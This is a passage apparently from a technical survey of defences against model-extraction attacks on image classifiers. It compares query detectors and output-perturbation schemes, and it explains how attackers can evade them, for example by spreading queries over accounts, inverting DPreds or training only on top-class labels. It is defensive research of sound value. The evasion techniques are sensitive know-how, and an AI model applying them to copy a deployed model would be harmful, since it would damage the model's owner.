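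| SEAT | Yao and colleagues | 500 | 77 | 75 | – | – | 0 |
| SEAT | Yang and colleagues | 500 | 72 | 76 | 65 | 81 | 6 |
| FDINet | Yao and colleagues | 50 | 98.0 | 100 | – | – | 1.7–1.8 |
| FDINet | Yang and colleagues | 50 | 86.4 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 1.7–1.8 |
| FDINet | Yao and colleagues | 500 | 100 | 100 | – | – | 0 |
| FDINet | Yang and colleagues | 500 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 2 |
| FDINet | *FlowGuard* | 1 | – | – | 54.5 | 100 | 53 |
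| FlowGuard | *FlowGuard* | 1 | – | – | 96.5 | 100 | 17 |
| Model-Guardian | Yang and colleagues | 50 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Model-Guardian | Yang and colleagues | 500 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 0–2 |
| Model-Guardian | Yang and colleagues | 1 | 91.5 | 98.4 | 97.2 | 96.4 | 2.3–6.1 |

Yao's group and Yang's group agree closely about PRADA and SEAT. In Yang's tests, PRADA flagged honest batches of 500 more often than batches from any attack, so an alarm was slight evidence that a batch was honest. Yao's group got a similar result, and a faulty copy of PRADA doesn't explain it. The group used the official code, which on CIFAR-10 caught every batch of 500 from two attacks that alter real pictures, the type PRADA was designed to detect. But the threshold that caught them all also flagged 36% of honest batches.

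The apparently contradictory 84% in *FlowGuard* rests on very little evidence. PRADA decides at each moment whether an account is under suspicion, rather than judging each query separately. The 200 MAZE queries from one account therefore amount to a single alarm, and the 0% false positive rate means that one honest sequence of 200 queries raised none. PRADA's published rule requires a minimum number of distances before it can raise an alarm, so it could flag at most 99 of the 200 queries. A rate of 84% corresponds to an alarm from the 33rd query onwards, so *FlowGuard* probably lowered that minimum. The 83.3% for DisGUIDE is not a whole number of queries out of 200, so that test must have used a different number of queries. Yang's result, based on many batches, is the better guide to how PRADA performs on these attacks.

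Yao's and Yang's results for FDINet differ modestly. On DFME, Yao and colleagues, who invented FDINet, measured 100% and Yang and colleagues measured 89.9%, but the gap disappears with batches of 500. The two groups protected different victims, which could explain the gap because FDINet's distances depend on the victim's layers. Yao's victim was a VGG19 with 87.73% accuracy, and Yang's was a ResNet-34 with 95.54%. A slightly stricter cut-off in Yang's test could also explain the gap.

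*FlowGuard* counted single queries, which helps explain the 53% false positive rate it reports for FDINet. Yao and colleagues found that FDINet flagged up to 34.6% of an honest account's queries on CIFAR-10, and they rely on the vote over a batch to correct this. For DisGUIDE, the cut-off was also badly placed. FDINet reached an AUC of 0.988 against that attack, where AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random attack query as more suspicious than a random honest one. A stricter cut-off would have removed most of the false positives and still caught nearly all the attack queries.

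For MAZE, by contrast, FDINet's AUC was 0.488, no better than chance, so changing the cut-off would not have helped. Nor would judging queries in batches. With 54.5% of attack queries and 53% of honest queries flagged, a majority vote over 500 independent queries would catch about 98% of MAZE's batches but also flag about 90% of honest ones. Yang and colleagues report the same 98%, but with only 2% of honest batches flagged. The two teams must have measured different things, and the most likely source of the difference is MAZE itself. Its inventors did not share their code with Truong's group, so later researchers may have used different versions, and the images MAZE generates also change as the attack proceeds.

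FlowGuard may have used an unusual set of MAZE queries. In an example with five honest and five MAZE pictures, the log-likelihoods of the honest pictures spread over more than 8,400 units and those of the MAZE pictures over only 155, so the generator may have been producing nearly the same picture each time. If so, two hundred near-copies would test FDINet little more than a single picture would. The experiment ran only once per condition, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with another generator.

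### Attackers with many accounts

*FlowGuard* also includes a test in which the attacker spreads 200 queries over 100 accounts. PRADA's detection rate fell to 0% for both attacks, while FlowGuard's stayed at 96.5% and 100%. Each account sent only two queries, too few for PRADA to test their distribution. FlowGuard ignores which account a query comes from, so spreading the queries doesn't affect its detection.

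A real attack would be much larger. If 20 million queries were split across 100 accounts, each account would send 200,000, which is plenty for PRADA to analyse. PRADA might still miss the attack, given its results when the queries were not split. To keep every account at 100 queries, the attacker would need 200,000 accounts.

Yao and colleagues take a different approach and try to find out which accounts belong together. They noticed that queries from the same attack have similar distances to the anchors. For two suspicious accounts $u$ and $v$, they compare the average distances with a two-sample test,

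$$t=\frac{\bar I_u-\bar I_v}{s\,\sqrt{1/n_u+1/n_v}},$$

where $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of measurements and $s$ is their pooled spread. If the difference is too small to be statistically significant at the 5% level, FDINet treats the two accounts as colluding. Yao and colleagues simulated a service with 100 accounts, of which 2 to 20 worked together, and report an accuracy above 91% for every attack.

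That accuracy could mean two things, depending on which accounts $N$ counts in the paper's formula. Elsewhere in the paper, $N$ is the number of colluding accounts alone. If it means the same here, the 91% is the share of colluding pairs that FDINet recognised and doesn't measure errors on honest pairs. If $N$ covers all 100 accounts, there are 4,950 pairs, of which at most 190 collude, so a detector that never reported collusion would score at least 96%.

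When the test finds no significant difference between two accounts, that is weak evidence that they belong together, and this result is more likely when the accounts have sent few queries. Each simulated account sent 50,000, so the experiment does not cover an attacker who sends only a few from each account. FDINet also failed to distinguish accounts running two different attacks that drew their pictures from the same collection. It apparently responds to the source of the pictures, so two unconnected customers who upload the same kind of unfamiliar photograph could look like accomplices. FDINet first filters out accounts that look benign, but this protects such customers only if the filter classifies them as benign.

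### Are artifacts necessary?

FDINet is trained without generated pictures, yet it detects nearly every batch of DFME queries. The queries are so far from the victim's training data that a detector trained to separate one collection of photographs from another will flag them. FlowGuard, trained only on legitimate pictures, gets similar results on DisGUIDE. A detector therefore doesn't need artifacts to catch these attacks, so Model-Guardian's high detection rates on them are weak evidence that it relies on artifacts.

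These results don't show that FDINet ignores artifacts, either. Up-sampling traces may push a query away from the anchors in the victim's layers or lower its likelihood under a flow, so the rival detectors might respond to traces even if they weren't designed to. But FDINet also flags most batches of real photographs from CINIC-10, which contain no generator traces, so distance from the training data is enough to trigger it.

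The strongest evidence for checking for artifacts comes from realistic generated pictures. Yang and colleagues ran FDINet on their collections of GAN and diffusion pictures, in batches of 50. It caught 90.7% of the GAN batches and 81.0% of the diffusion batches, while Model-Guardian caught 98.4% and 97.0%, with about the same number of false positives. The gap is wider for diffusion models, whose pictures look most like photographs. However, Model-Guardian had an advantage because it was trained on both kinds of picture and FDINet on neither. FDINet may also have caught many of these pictures only because they showed things outside CIFAR-10's ten classes.

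The two approaches should differ most on real photographs from outside the victim's field. FDINet learns to classify such photographs as malicious, so a customer who uploads holiday pictures to a traffic-sign classifier would look like an attacker. A detector that relies on generator traces, such as Model-Guardian, should let those pictures through, but it should also miss an attacker who sends real photographs, whom FDINet would often catch. Yang and colleagues compared the detectors only on generated queries, so they did not test either effect. Running both detectors on unfamiliar photographs from honest users would show how much Model-Guardian gains from looking at traces. FDINet's false positive rate on these photographs would probably be higher than the low rates reported so far.

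## How output perturbation works

Output perturbation changes the answers that everyone receives, so a defender can use it without reliably telling attackers from customers. Most customers of an image classifier want only the top class, or at most the order of the few most likely classes, while the attacker trains the clone on every number in the answer. The perturbation is meant to disrupt this training but leave customers with a usable answer.

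An attacker needs far fewer queries when the victim returns full probabilities instead of only the top class. In *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using real photographs. With full probabilities, 4,800 queries produced a clone that chose the same top class as the victim on 78% of test pictures. With the top class alone, the same result took 19,200 queries.

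Because the service alters each answer separately, an attacker gains nothing by spreading the queries over many accounts. The drawback is that honest customers get altered answers too. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, point out that customers use the probabilities to judge how far they can trust an answer. They therefore count two costs of a defence, the loss of benign accuracy and the distance between the true answer $y$ and the altered answer $\tilde y$:

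$$\|\tilde y-y\|_1=\sum_i|\tilde y_i-y_i|.$$

The distance is 0 if the service changes nothing, and 2 if it moves all the probability to classes that had none.

### Reverse Sigmoid

Lee's group proposed one of the earliest methods, Reverse Sigmoid. It lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it:

$$\tilde y_i=\alpha\Big(y_i-\beta\big(s(\gamma\,s^{-1}(y_i))-\tfrac12\big)\Big),\qquad s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

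Here $\beta$ sets the size of the change, $\gamma$ sets its shape, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest equally among the other nine. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the top class drops to 0.436 and each of the others rises from 0.011 to 0.063.

The formula is hard to undo because different probabilities can produce the same output. Before rescaling, both 0.01 and 0.05 become 0.123. An attacker who sees 0.123 can't tell which it was, and with $K$ classes there may be up to $2^K$ possible combinations. Very small probabilities rise even further, such as from 0.0001 to 0.215. Reverse Sigmoid therefore changes the order of the unlikely classes, and customers can rely only on the top class.

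Perturbation can change even the top class when no class clearly dominates. On CIFAR-10, the protected classifier agreed with the unprotected one on 85% of pictures, though its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%. The defence affected the clone much more. After 19,200 queries, the clone agreed with the victim on 40% of pictures, compared with 82% without the defence.

### Turning the clone's training in a wrong direction

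Reverse Sigmoid uses a fixed formula. MAD, short for "maximizing angular deviation", instead calculates for each query which false answer would do the most damage. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, start from the usual way of training a clone, which minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i y_i\log C_i(x)$. Each training step then moves the clone's parameters in the direction

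$$u=\sum_i y_i\,g_i,\qquad g_i=\nabla_{\theta_C}\log C_i(x).$$

The vector $g_i$ is the change in the parameters that would most quickly raise the clone's probability for class $i$. The service's answer $\tilde y$ sets the weight of each vector in the clone's next update, so the defender partly controls that update by choosing $\tilde y$.

MAD looks for the answer that turns the step furthest from its true direction, within a limit $\epsilon$ on the distance $\|\tilde y-y\|_1$. An exact search is difficult, so Orekondy's group uses a shortcut. The defender tries each answer that puts all the probability on a single class, and keeps the one whose step deviates most, $y^*$. The service then returns a mixture,

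$$\tilde y=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,y^*,$$

with $\alpha$ as large as the limit allows.

Mazeika's group replaced the angle with a simpler objective in a method called gradient redirection. The defender picks a target direction $z$ and maximises the inner product of the clone's step with $z$. Each unit of probability on class $i$ contributes $g_i\cdot z$ to this product. The defender therefore moves $\epsilon/2$ of probability to the class with the highest contribution and takes it from the classes with the lowest. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure is optimal.

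A clone with three classes and two parameters illustrates both methods. Let $g_1=(1,0)$, $g_2=(0,1)$ and $g_3=(-1,-1)$, and let the limit be $\epsilon=0.76$. For gradient redirection, let $z$ point directly away from the true step.

| Answer | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Clone's step | Angle from true step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | (0.85, 0) | 0° |
| MAD | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.43 | (0.11, −0.40) | 75° |
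| Gradient redirection | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.43 | (0.09, −0.38) | 77° |

Both methods keep class 1 as the top prediction, yet the clone now moves almost at right angles to the true direction. In a real network with millions of parameters, the effect is weaker. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon$ just below 1, Orekondy and colleagues measured an average deviation of only 24.9°, even though the defender in this experiment knew the clone's parameters. The cosine of 24.9° is 0.91, so most of each step still pointed the right way and the clone still learned, though more slowly.

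The limit is just below 1 because MAD moves $\epsilon/2$ of the probability to another class. If the victim gives its top class a probability of 1, the other class overtakes it as soon as $\epsilon$ exceeds 1. Below that limit, MAD changes the top class only when the victim gave that class a probability below 1.

In practice the defender doesn't have the clone, so it must calculate the vectors $g_i$ on a stand-in network. Orekondy's group got the best results with a network whose parameters were random and untrained. Against an attacker who sent 50,000 unrelated real photographs, MAD lowered clone accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the victim's accuracy by less than one point. On a set of 200 bird species, clone accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the victim's accuracy fell by two points.

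Mazeika and colleagues re-tested MAD on CIFAR-10, with ImageNet photographs as queries, and found that its effectiveness depends heavily on what the defender is willing to give up. When the defender allowed a five-point loss in benign accuracy, the clone's error rate was 22.6% with MAD and 10.6% with random noise. When the defender instead limited the size of the changes to a distance of 0.5, the error rate was 9.5% with MAD and 9.3% with either random noise or Reverse Sigmoid. GRAD², their complete defence built on gradient redirection, beat the best earlier methods for most limits on accuracy loss and distance.

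Gradient redirection also takes less computation than MAD. For each query, MAD needs a separate backward pass through the stand-in network for every class, so a classifier with 1,000 classes needs 1,000 backward passes. Gradient redirection adds roughly as much computation as three forward passes, regardless of the number of classes.

None of these three groups tested its defence against a data-free attack with a trained generator. Lee's and Mazeika's groups used mainly real pictures, and Orekondy's used real pictures and altered copies of them. The defences may not work equally well on generated queries, because the victim's predictions tend to be less confident on strange pictures, and MAD can then change the top class more often.

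### Ensembles and altered inputs

A diverse ensemble (EDM) uses several victim models instead of one. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) explains that the defender trains these models to behave differently on out-of-distribution inputs. They should still agree on familiar pictures, so customers get consistent answers. A data-free attacker sends mostly unfamiliar pictures and would get answers that don't fit a single classifier. Since the models can also disagree about the top class, the ensemble could hinder an attacker who ignores the probabilities. Like FDINet, the ensemble relies on customers sending familiar pictures, and a customer with unusual photographs would get less reliable answers.

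APGP, published in 2023, is an accuracy-preserving perturbation. Yang and colleagues list it as costing no benign accuracy at all.

The defender can also alter the query instead of the answer. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking* (Wang et al., 2024) adds a randomly drawn pattern to each incoming picture and returns the victim model's answer to the marked picture. The victim model needs a little extra training, but the service doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem for every query.

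### DPreds

Model-Guardian's own perturbation, called Deceptive Predictions or DPreds, is much simpler than MAD. It adds the same number $r$ to each of the $k$ probabilities and rescales:

$$\tilde y_i=\frac{y_i+r}{1+kr}.$$

With ten classes and $r=0.5$, the divisor is 6. A top probability of 0.9 becomes $(0.9+0.5)/6=0.233$, and each of the other nine goes from 0.011 to $(0.011+0.5)/6=0.085$. The ranking doesn't change, because the same number is added to every entry and every sum is divided by the same number. The new output is one sixth of the original output plus five sixths of a flat one that gives every class 0.1.

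The formula is just as easy to run backwards:

$$y_i=(1+kr)\,\tilde y_i-r.$$

Putting in 0.233 gives 0.9 again, up to rounding. For a fixed $r$, every altered answer comes from exactly one true answer, so DPreds hides no information from an attacker who knows $r$. With ten classes and answers rounded to four decimal places, the attacker still recovers each probability to within 0.0003. With 1,000 classes, the divisor is 501 and the error can reach 0.025, which would obscure the smaller probabilities.

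An attacker who doesn't know $r$ can estimate it from $m$, the smallest value seen over many altered answers. A class with almost no probability comes back as $r/(1+kr)$, or 0.083 in the example, so $r\approx m/(1-km)$.

The altered answers are conspicuous, although Yang and colleagues want to hide the change from the attacker. With ten classes and $r=0.5$, every class gets a probability between 0.083 and 0.25, which is rare in ordinary answers. Model-Guardian alters only the answers to flagged queries, so the attacker could also learn which queries the detector caught.

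Yang's group measured DPreds alone by removing the detector and altering every answer. The table shows how this affects a top probability of 0.9 and the CIFAR-10 clones from two attacks.

| $r$ | 0.9 becomes | DFME clone accuracy | DisGUIDE clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 88.10% | 94.02% |
| 0.05 | 0.633 | 71.15% | 79.93% |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 72.34% | 77.04% |
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 66.04% | 72.52% |
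| 0.5 | 0.233 | 53.53% | 61.15% |
| 1 | 0.173 | 56.15% | 60.58% |
| 2 | 0.138 | 53.60% | 61.87% |

Clone accuracy falls about a third by $r=0.5$ and hardly changes after that. The small rises in between are probably due to chance. MAZE's clone was more accurate at $r=0.5$ (26.36%) than at $r=0.2$ (21.23%).

The clones must have become less accurate because the altered answers are harder to learn. A clone that matched those answers perfectly would choose the same top class as the victim for every picture, and so would be just as accurate. DFME, for example, works with the logarithms of the probabilities. On this scale, the gap between the top class and the others in the example above shrinks from 4.39 to 1.01, so a fitting error that was once too small to matter can now change the clone's top class.

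This also means the protection should disappear if the attacker inverts the formula before training. Apart from rounding, the attacker would then have the same data as from an undefended victim, and DFME's clone should return to about 88%. Yang and colleagues tested only attackers who trained on the altered answers without inverting them.

They describe DPreds as harmless to honest users whom the detector flags by mistake, because these users still get the right top class and ranking. But the distance in the example is 1.33, well above the limit of about 1 that Orekondy's group considered reasonable for CIFAR-10. A clinic that sends every picture with less than 80% confidence to a specialist would have to send all of its flagged pictures.

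### Attackers who keep only the top class

An attacker can get around DPreds without any algebra by discarding the probabilities and training on the top class. This works against every defence that leaves the top class unchanged, because the attacker gets the same training set with or without the defence and, apart from chance, the same clone. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *MisGUIDE* that perturbing probabilities does not help a service that returns only labels.

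*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) divides the methods into accuracy-preserving defences, which keep the top class, and accuracy-constrained ones, which may change it as long as benign accuracy stays above some threshold. DPreds and APGP belong to the first group, and Reverse Sigmoid is intended to. MAD belongs to the second, although it has a variant that keeps the top class.

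The accuracy an attacker loses by giving up the probabilities depends on the task and the attack. With 50,000 real photographs, Orekondy and colleagues found that the loss was only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but up to 23.4 points on the 200 bird species. When they trained the CIFAR-10 clone only on the top classes, it recovered nearly all its undefended accuracy against Reverse Sigmoid and the label-keeping variant of MAD. It still lost nine points against ordinary MAD, because some of the labels were wrong.

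DFMS allows a direct comparison of soft-label and hard-label data-free attacks. The soft-label version, which Yang tested, scored 91.24% without a defence and 62.07% under DPreds at $r=0.5$. Sanyal and colleagues report 84.51% for the hard-label version, with 8 million queries instead of 20 million. An attacker who switched to the hard-label version should therefore gain about 22 points, and no value of $r$ would prevent it.

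An attacker using DFME can't make this switch as easily, because DFME's gradient estimates need soft labels. They would do better to invert DPreds or choose another attack.

To hurt an attacker who uses only labels, a service has to return some wrong labels. If it can't tell who is asking, some of those wrong labels will go to honest customers. This is a strong reason to combine perturbation with a detector, which lets the service reserve wrong labels for suspicious queries.

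### Attackers who expect altered answers

Instead of taking the answers at face value or discarding the probabilities, an attacker can repair the answers before training. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a recovery function that turns the altered answers into estimates of the true ones. The inverse formula for DPreds is one such function. If a defence adds fresh random noise to each answer, the attacker could send the same picture $n$ times and average the results, which reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

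The evidence on recovery is mixed. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to undo Reverse Sigmoid, using 16,670 pairs of true and altered answers that a real attacker would not normally have. The resulting clone agreed with the victim on only 22% of pictures. A clone trained directly on the altered answers had reached 40% in their main test, so this recovery attack was probably a poor one. An attacker who used only the top class of each answer reached 78%. Orekondy's group tried repeated queries, different clone architectures and different training algorithms against MAD, and also found that using only the top class worked best.

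According to *ModelGuard*, a later paper from Tang's group, existing perturbation methods cannot effectively stop the latest attackers who adapt to them. Its defence alters the answers so that they reveal little about the true ones, whatever function the attacker uses to recover them. The paper reports better protection against adaptive attackers than earlier defences provide, with less loss of utility.

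An altered answer can hide information only if several different true answers could have produced it. Reverse Sigmoid meets this condition for some probabilities and coarse rounding meets it for all of them, but DPreds does not. Making $r$ larger doesn't help, except where rounding has an effect. Drawing a new random $r$ for each query wouldn't help much either, since the smallest value in each answer would usually reveal $r$.

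Research since ModelGuard has moved towards theory. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses which defences are best when the defender knows the attacker's learning method, and what a defence can guarantee in the worst case when the defender doesn't know it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) still lists balancing a model's usefulness against its security as a critical challenge.

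## Detection and perturbation measured against the same attacks

A fair comparison of detection and perturbation must use the same attacks and the same measure, clone accuracy, for both. Yang and colleagues ran seven attacks against Model-Guardian and eight other defences. Most of the eight either alter the victim's answers or, like Nasty Teacher, train the victim so that its answers are harder to learn from. PoW (proof of work) instead makes the attacker do extra computation for each query.

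The table shows how much each defence lowers benign accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points. The other columns give clone accuracy in per cent for DFME and for DisGUIDE, the strongest of the seven attacks.

| Defence | Benign accuracy lost, CIFAR-10 | DFME, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-10 | DisGUIDE, CIFAR-100 | DisGUIDE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.10 | 94.02 | 69.47 | 61.64 |
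| EDM | 0.48 | 83.70 | 89.32 | 63.15 | 57.46 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 0.92 | 82.02 | 88.19 | 63.94 | 57.50 |
| PoW | 2.32 | 81.76 | 87.63 | 65.72 | 57.68 |
| InI | 0.57 | 78.67 | 86.69 | 64.54 | 54.03 |
| MAD | 0.38 | 70.53 | 69.57 | 58.72 | 47.45 |
| Reverse Sigmoid | 3.73 | 67.84 | 69.08 | 53.74 | 48.29 |
| Nasty Teacher | 0.82 | 61.79 | 68.87 | 50.85 | 43.98 |
| APGP | 0 | 52.27 | 61.13 | 42.38 | 38.43 |
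| Model-Guardian | 0 | 11.81 | 14.93 | 9.64 | 14.41 |

APGP is the best of the other defenses on all seven attacks and all three datasets, but the CIFAR-10 clones that DFME and DisGUIDE produce against it are still more than four times as accurate as those they produce against Model-Guardian. Across the attacks, clones produced against Model-Guardian have accuracies between 10.63% and 14.93% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. Their accuracy is at most 9.64% on CIFAR-100 and 14.41% on ImageNet.

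In the table, PoW lowers benign accuracy by 2.32 points, and it is unclear why, since extra computation delays an answer but shouldn't change it. It is also puzzling that the undefended DisGUIDE results match the 94.02% and 69.47% that *CaBaGE* (Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues, 2024) quotes from the original DisGUIDE paper, whose first author was also Rosenthal. *CaBaGE* lists the CIFAR-100 victim's accuracy as 77.52%, while Yang's victim scored 78.52%. These small mismatches can't explain a gap of 40 points, but a difference in the number of queries might.

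### What the cut-off contributes

Model-Guardian's rule for closing accounts stops a detected attacker after 50,000 queries. That is 0.25% of the query budget on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and 0.5% on CIFAR-100. The perturbation methods have no such rule, so the comparison is between a very short attack and very long ones. A data-free attack that stops after 50,000 queries might fail even against an unprotected service, but Yang and colleagues do not report a test of this.

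The Model-Guardian paper's ablation, which removed one part of the system at a time, comes close to comparing detection and perturbation against the same attacks. The table gives the resulting clone accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Complete system | Without DPreds | Without the detector | Pixels instead of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 45.60 | 11.27 | 13.95 | 26.36 | 23.74 |
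| DFME | 88.10 | 11.81 | 15.22 | 53.53 | 13.58 |
| DFMS | 91.24 | 12.95 | 16.86 | 62.07 | 48.63 |
| DisGUIDE | 94.02 | 14.93 | 17.94 | 61.15 | 45.32 |
| QUDA | 86.94 | 13.72 | 18.87 | 53.03 | 37.05 |

Without DPreds, the service presumably returns true probabilities even for flagged queries, and its only defense is to close the account. The detector flags more than 90% of the queries from each of these attacks, so the service should close every attacker's account at the first opportunity, leaving the attacker with about 50,000 correct soft labels. With those, DFME's clone reached 15.22% accuracy, down from 88.10%. Adding DPreds lowered it by only another 3.41 points. Across the five attacks, closing accounts alone achieves between 92% and 96% of the complete system's reduction in clone accuracy.

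DPreds has a much larger effect when used alone, because the attacker then collects altered answers for all 20 million queries. Even so, it only roughly matches APGP, with 53.53% against APGP's 52.27% under DFME, and 61.15% against 61.13% under DisGUIDE. Model-Guardian's lead over APGP therefore comes from closing accounts, not from a better way of altering answers. Combining APGP with the same detector and cut-off would probably make clones about as poor as Model-Guardian does.

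The detector is still essential to this result because it decides whom to stop. A limit of 50,000 queries for everyone would also stop large honest customers. But the comparison does not show that detection works better than perturbation when the attacker has the same number of answers to learn from. To test that, Yang and colleagues would need to run the undefended attacks and the perturbation methods with 50,000 queries each.

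### How good a clone 50,000 queries can buy

Other papers report attacks with small budgets and no defence, but their results differ widely. The table lists results for CIFAR-10. The figures from Thesia and Suthar measure agreement, which is the share of pictures that the clone and the victim assign to the same class. The other figures measure accuracy.

| Attack | Queries | Result | Reported by |
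|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | 10,000 | 62.3% (hard labels), 70.4% (soft labels) | Thesia and Suthar |
| DFME | 100,000 | 85.2% (hard labels), 87.8% (soft labels) | Thesia and Suthar |
| DFME | 250,000 | 12.35% (hard labels) | Pei and colleagues |
| DFME | about 10 million | 85% (soft labels) | Truong and colleagues |
| DisGUIDE | 250,000 | 18.05% | Rosenthal and colleagues |
| CaBaGE | 250,000 | 26.03% | Rosenthal and colleagues |
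| IDEAL | 50,000 | 33.88% (hard labels) | Pei and colleagues |
| IDEAL | 250,000 | 20.40% | Rosenthal and colleagues |
| DFTA | 50,000 | 39.45% (hard labels) | Pei and colleagues |
| QEDG | 30,000 | 43.86% (hard labels) | Pei and colleagues |

The difference between agreement and accuracy can't explain the conflict over DFME, because the two measures can differ by at most five points if the victim errs on 5% of pictures. By Thesia and Suthar's figures, DFME would need about a hundredth of the queries that its inventors, Truong and colleagues, needed to reach 85%. In the original attack, 10,000 queries allow fewer than six rounds and 28 updates of the clone, which seems too few for it to learn to recognise most of the pictures. Thesia and Suthar may have started from a clone that had already learned from real photographs, as their victims had, but they do not say so.

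Most other evidence suggests that DFME performs much worse. *MEGEX* (2021), which compares DFME with an attack that also uses explanations of the victim's answers, describes restarting any run whose clone was still below 40% after 10 million queries. In Yang's ablation, DFME's clone scored 15.22% when the service closed the account at 50,000 queries. It should have scored far more if DFME could reach 70% agreement with 10,000 soft labels.

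The two results for IDEAL also conflict, and Rosenthal and colleagues found a likely reason. IDEAL's published code sends the victim many altered versions of each picture, but its paper counts them as one query. For the CIFAR datasets, the real number of queries is 162 times the reported number. If Pei and colleagues used that code unchanged, their 50,000 queries were about 8.1 million. Rosenthal's group removed the extra queries and got only 20.40%, even with a budget of 250,000.

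With the attacks Yang's group tested, 50,000 queries probably produce a CIFAR-10 clone with an accuracy between 10% and 20%. The low scores in the comparison are close to what a strict query limit alone would produce.

This protection does not cover QEDG, which finishes before Model-Guardian can close the account and does not use the probabilities that DPreds alters. QEDG's clone should therefore reach about 44% even if the detector flags every query.

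The protection also does not extend to every task. Rosenthal and colleagues used 25,000 queries to copy a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the copy reached 94.49% accuracy, against 99.27% for the victim. DisGUIDE reached 91.23% with the same number of queries. With 100,000 queries, CaBaGE copied three different house-number classifiers with accuracies between 76% and 84%. A cut-off at 50,000 queries would come too late to protect the digit classifier and perhaps some of the others. Yang's group tested only photographs of objects, which are much harder to learn.

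### A result that the stopping rule does not explain

The last column of the ablation does not fit the account-closing rule as Yang and colleagues describe it. When they trained the detector on pixels instead of gradients, clone accuracy rose to 48.63% for DFMS and 45.32% for DisGUIDE, which they take as evidence that gradients make the defence more effective. But in the per-query test, the pixel detector still flagged 61.09% of DFMS's queries and 76.34% of DisGUIDE's, both above the 50% at which the service closes an account.

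Chance is not a plausible explanation. The pixel detector did worst on QUDA, where it flagged 56.92% of queries. At that rate, it would flag about 28,460 of 50,000 queries, well above the 25,000 needed to close the account. If its errors were independent, that count would typically vary by only about 110. The service should therefore have closed the account in every run, as it apparently did with the gradient detector, and the QUDA clone should have scored well below 37.05%.

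The reported figures also do not fit a service without a cut-off. DisGUIDE's clone scored 61.15% when the service altered every answer and never closed the account. Without a cut-off, a pixel detector that lets nearly a quarter of the queries through unaltered should have allowed a clone at least as good, but the clone scored 45.32%. The figures lie between those expected with and without a cut-off, as if the service had closed some accounts late or only in some of the five runs.

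One possible cause is that the pixel detector misses more of a generator's early queries than the per-query test suggests. The service would then leave the account open at 50,000 queries and close it only once the flagged share rose above half. Another is that the ablation used a different threshold. A log of when the service closed each account would settle the question. Without one, the ablation is weaker evidence for gradients than the detection rates are, because a detector needs to flag only a little over half of an attacker's queries for the stated rule to work.

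### Altering only the suspicious answers

Several other systems also begin with a detector but let the suspicious user keep querying. The quality of the clone then depends on the answers the service returns.

Adaptive Misinformation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi presented in 2020, uses an out-of-distribution detector to judge whether a query resembles the victim's training data. If it does, the sender gets the victim's normal answer. Otherwise, the sender gets an answer meant to mislead the clone. Unlike DPreds, the defense can change the top class. An honest customer whose picture looks unfamiliar also gets a misleading answer.

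Gurve and colleagues tried to reduce that harm in MisGUIDE. Its detector is a vision transformer, a type of image network that compares patches of a picture with one another. They took a transformer pre-trained on a large photograph collection and trained it further on the victim's data. It turns each picture into a list of 1,024 numbers, $h(x)$. For each class $c$, the defender records the average $\mu_c$ of these lists over the training pictures and their covariance $\Sigma_c$, which describes how the numbers vary together. A query's distance from the nearest class is

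$$D(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to a deviation in directions where the training pictures vary little. When $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random answer with probability $p$ and the true answer otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose $p=0.7$ as the best compromise. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the accuracy of DFME's clone from 88.4% to 22.5% and that of DisGUIDE's from 94.2% to 24.3%. With hard labels, the accuracy of DisGUIDE's clone fell from 87.5% to 27.3%.

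The victim's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.8%, which suggests that the detector flags roughly 6% of honest pictures. A random answer is right one time in ten, so flagging an honest picture reduces the expected number of correct answers by about $0.7\times(0.955-0.1)=0.6$. Dividing the 3.7-point loss by 0.6 gives the estimate. The share would be higher if the victim often got the flagged pictures wrong anyway.

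MisGUIDE is an odd choice for a commercial service, because the transformer it uses as a defense classifies CIFAR-10 pictures more accurately (98.1%) than the model the service sells.

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, argue that single queries are a poor basis for judgement, since honest customers sometimes send strange pictures and attackers sometimes send ordinary ones. Their system, D-ADD, keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries, 64 of them for CIFAR-10. It stores only the features that the victim computes from each picture and groups them by predicted class. For each class it compares the average $\mu^a_c$ and covariance $\Sigma^a_c$ of the account's pictures with the values $\mu^r_c$ and $\Sigma^r_c$ from the training data:

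$$d_c=\|\mu^r_c-\mu^a_c\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\Sigma^r_c+\Sigma^a_c-2\,(\Sigma^r_c\Sigma^a_c)^{1/2}\right].$$

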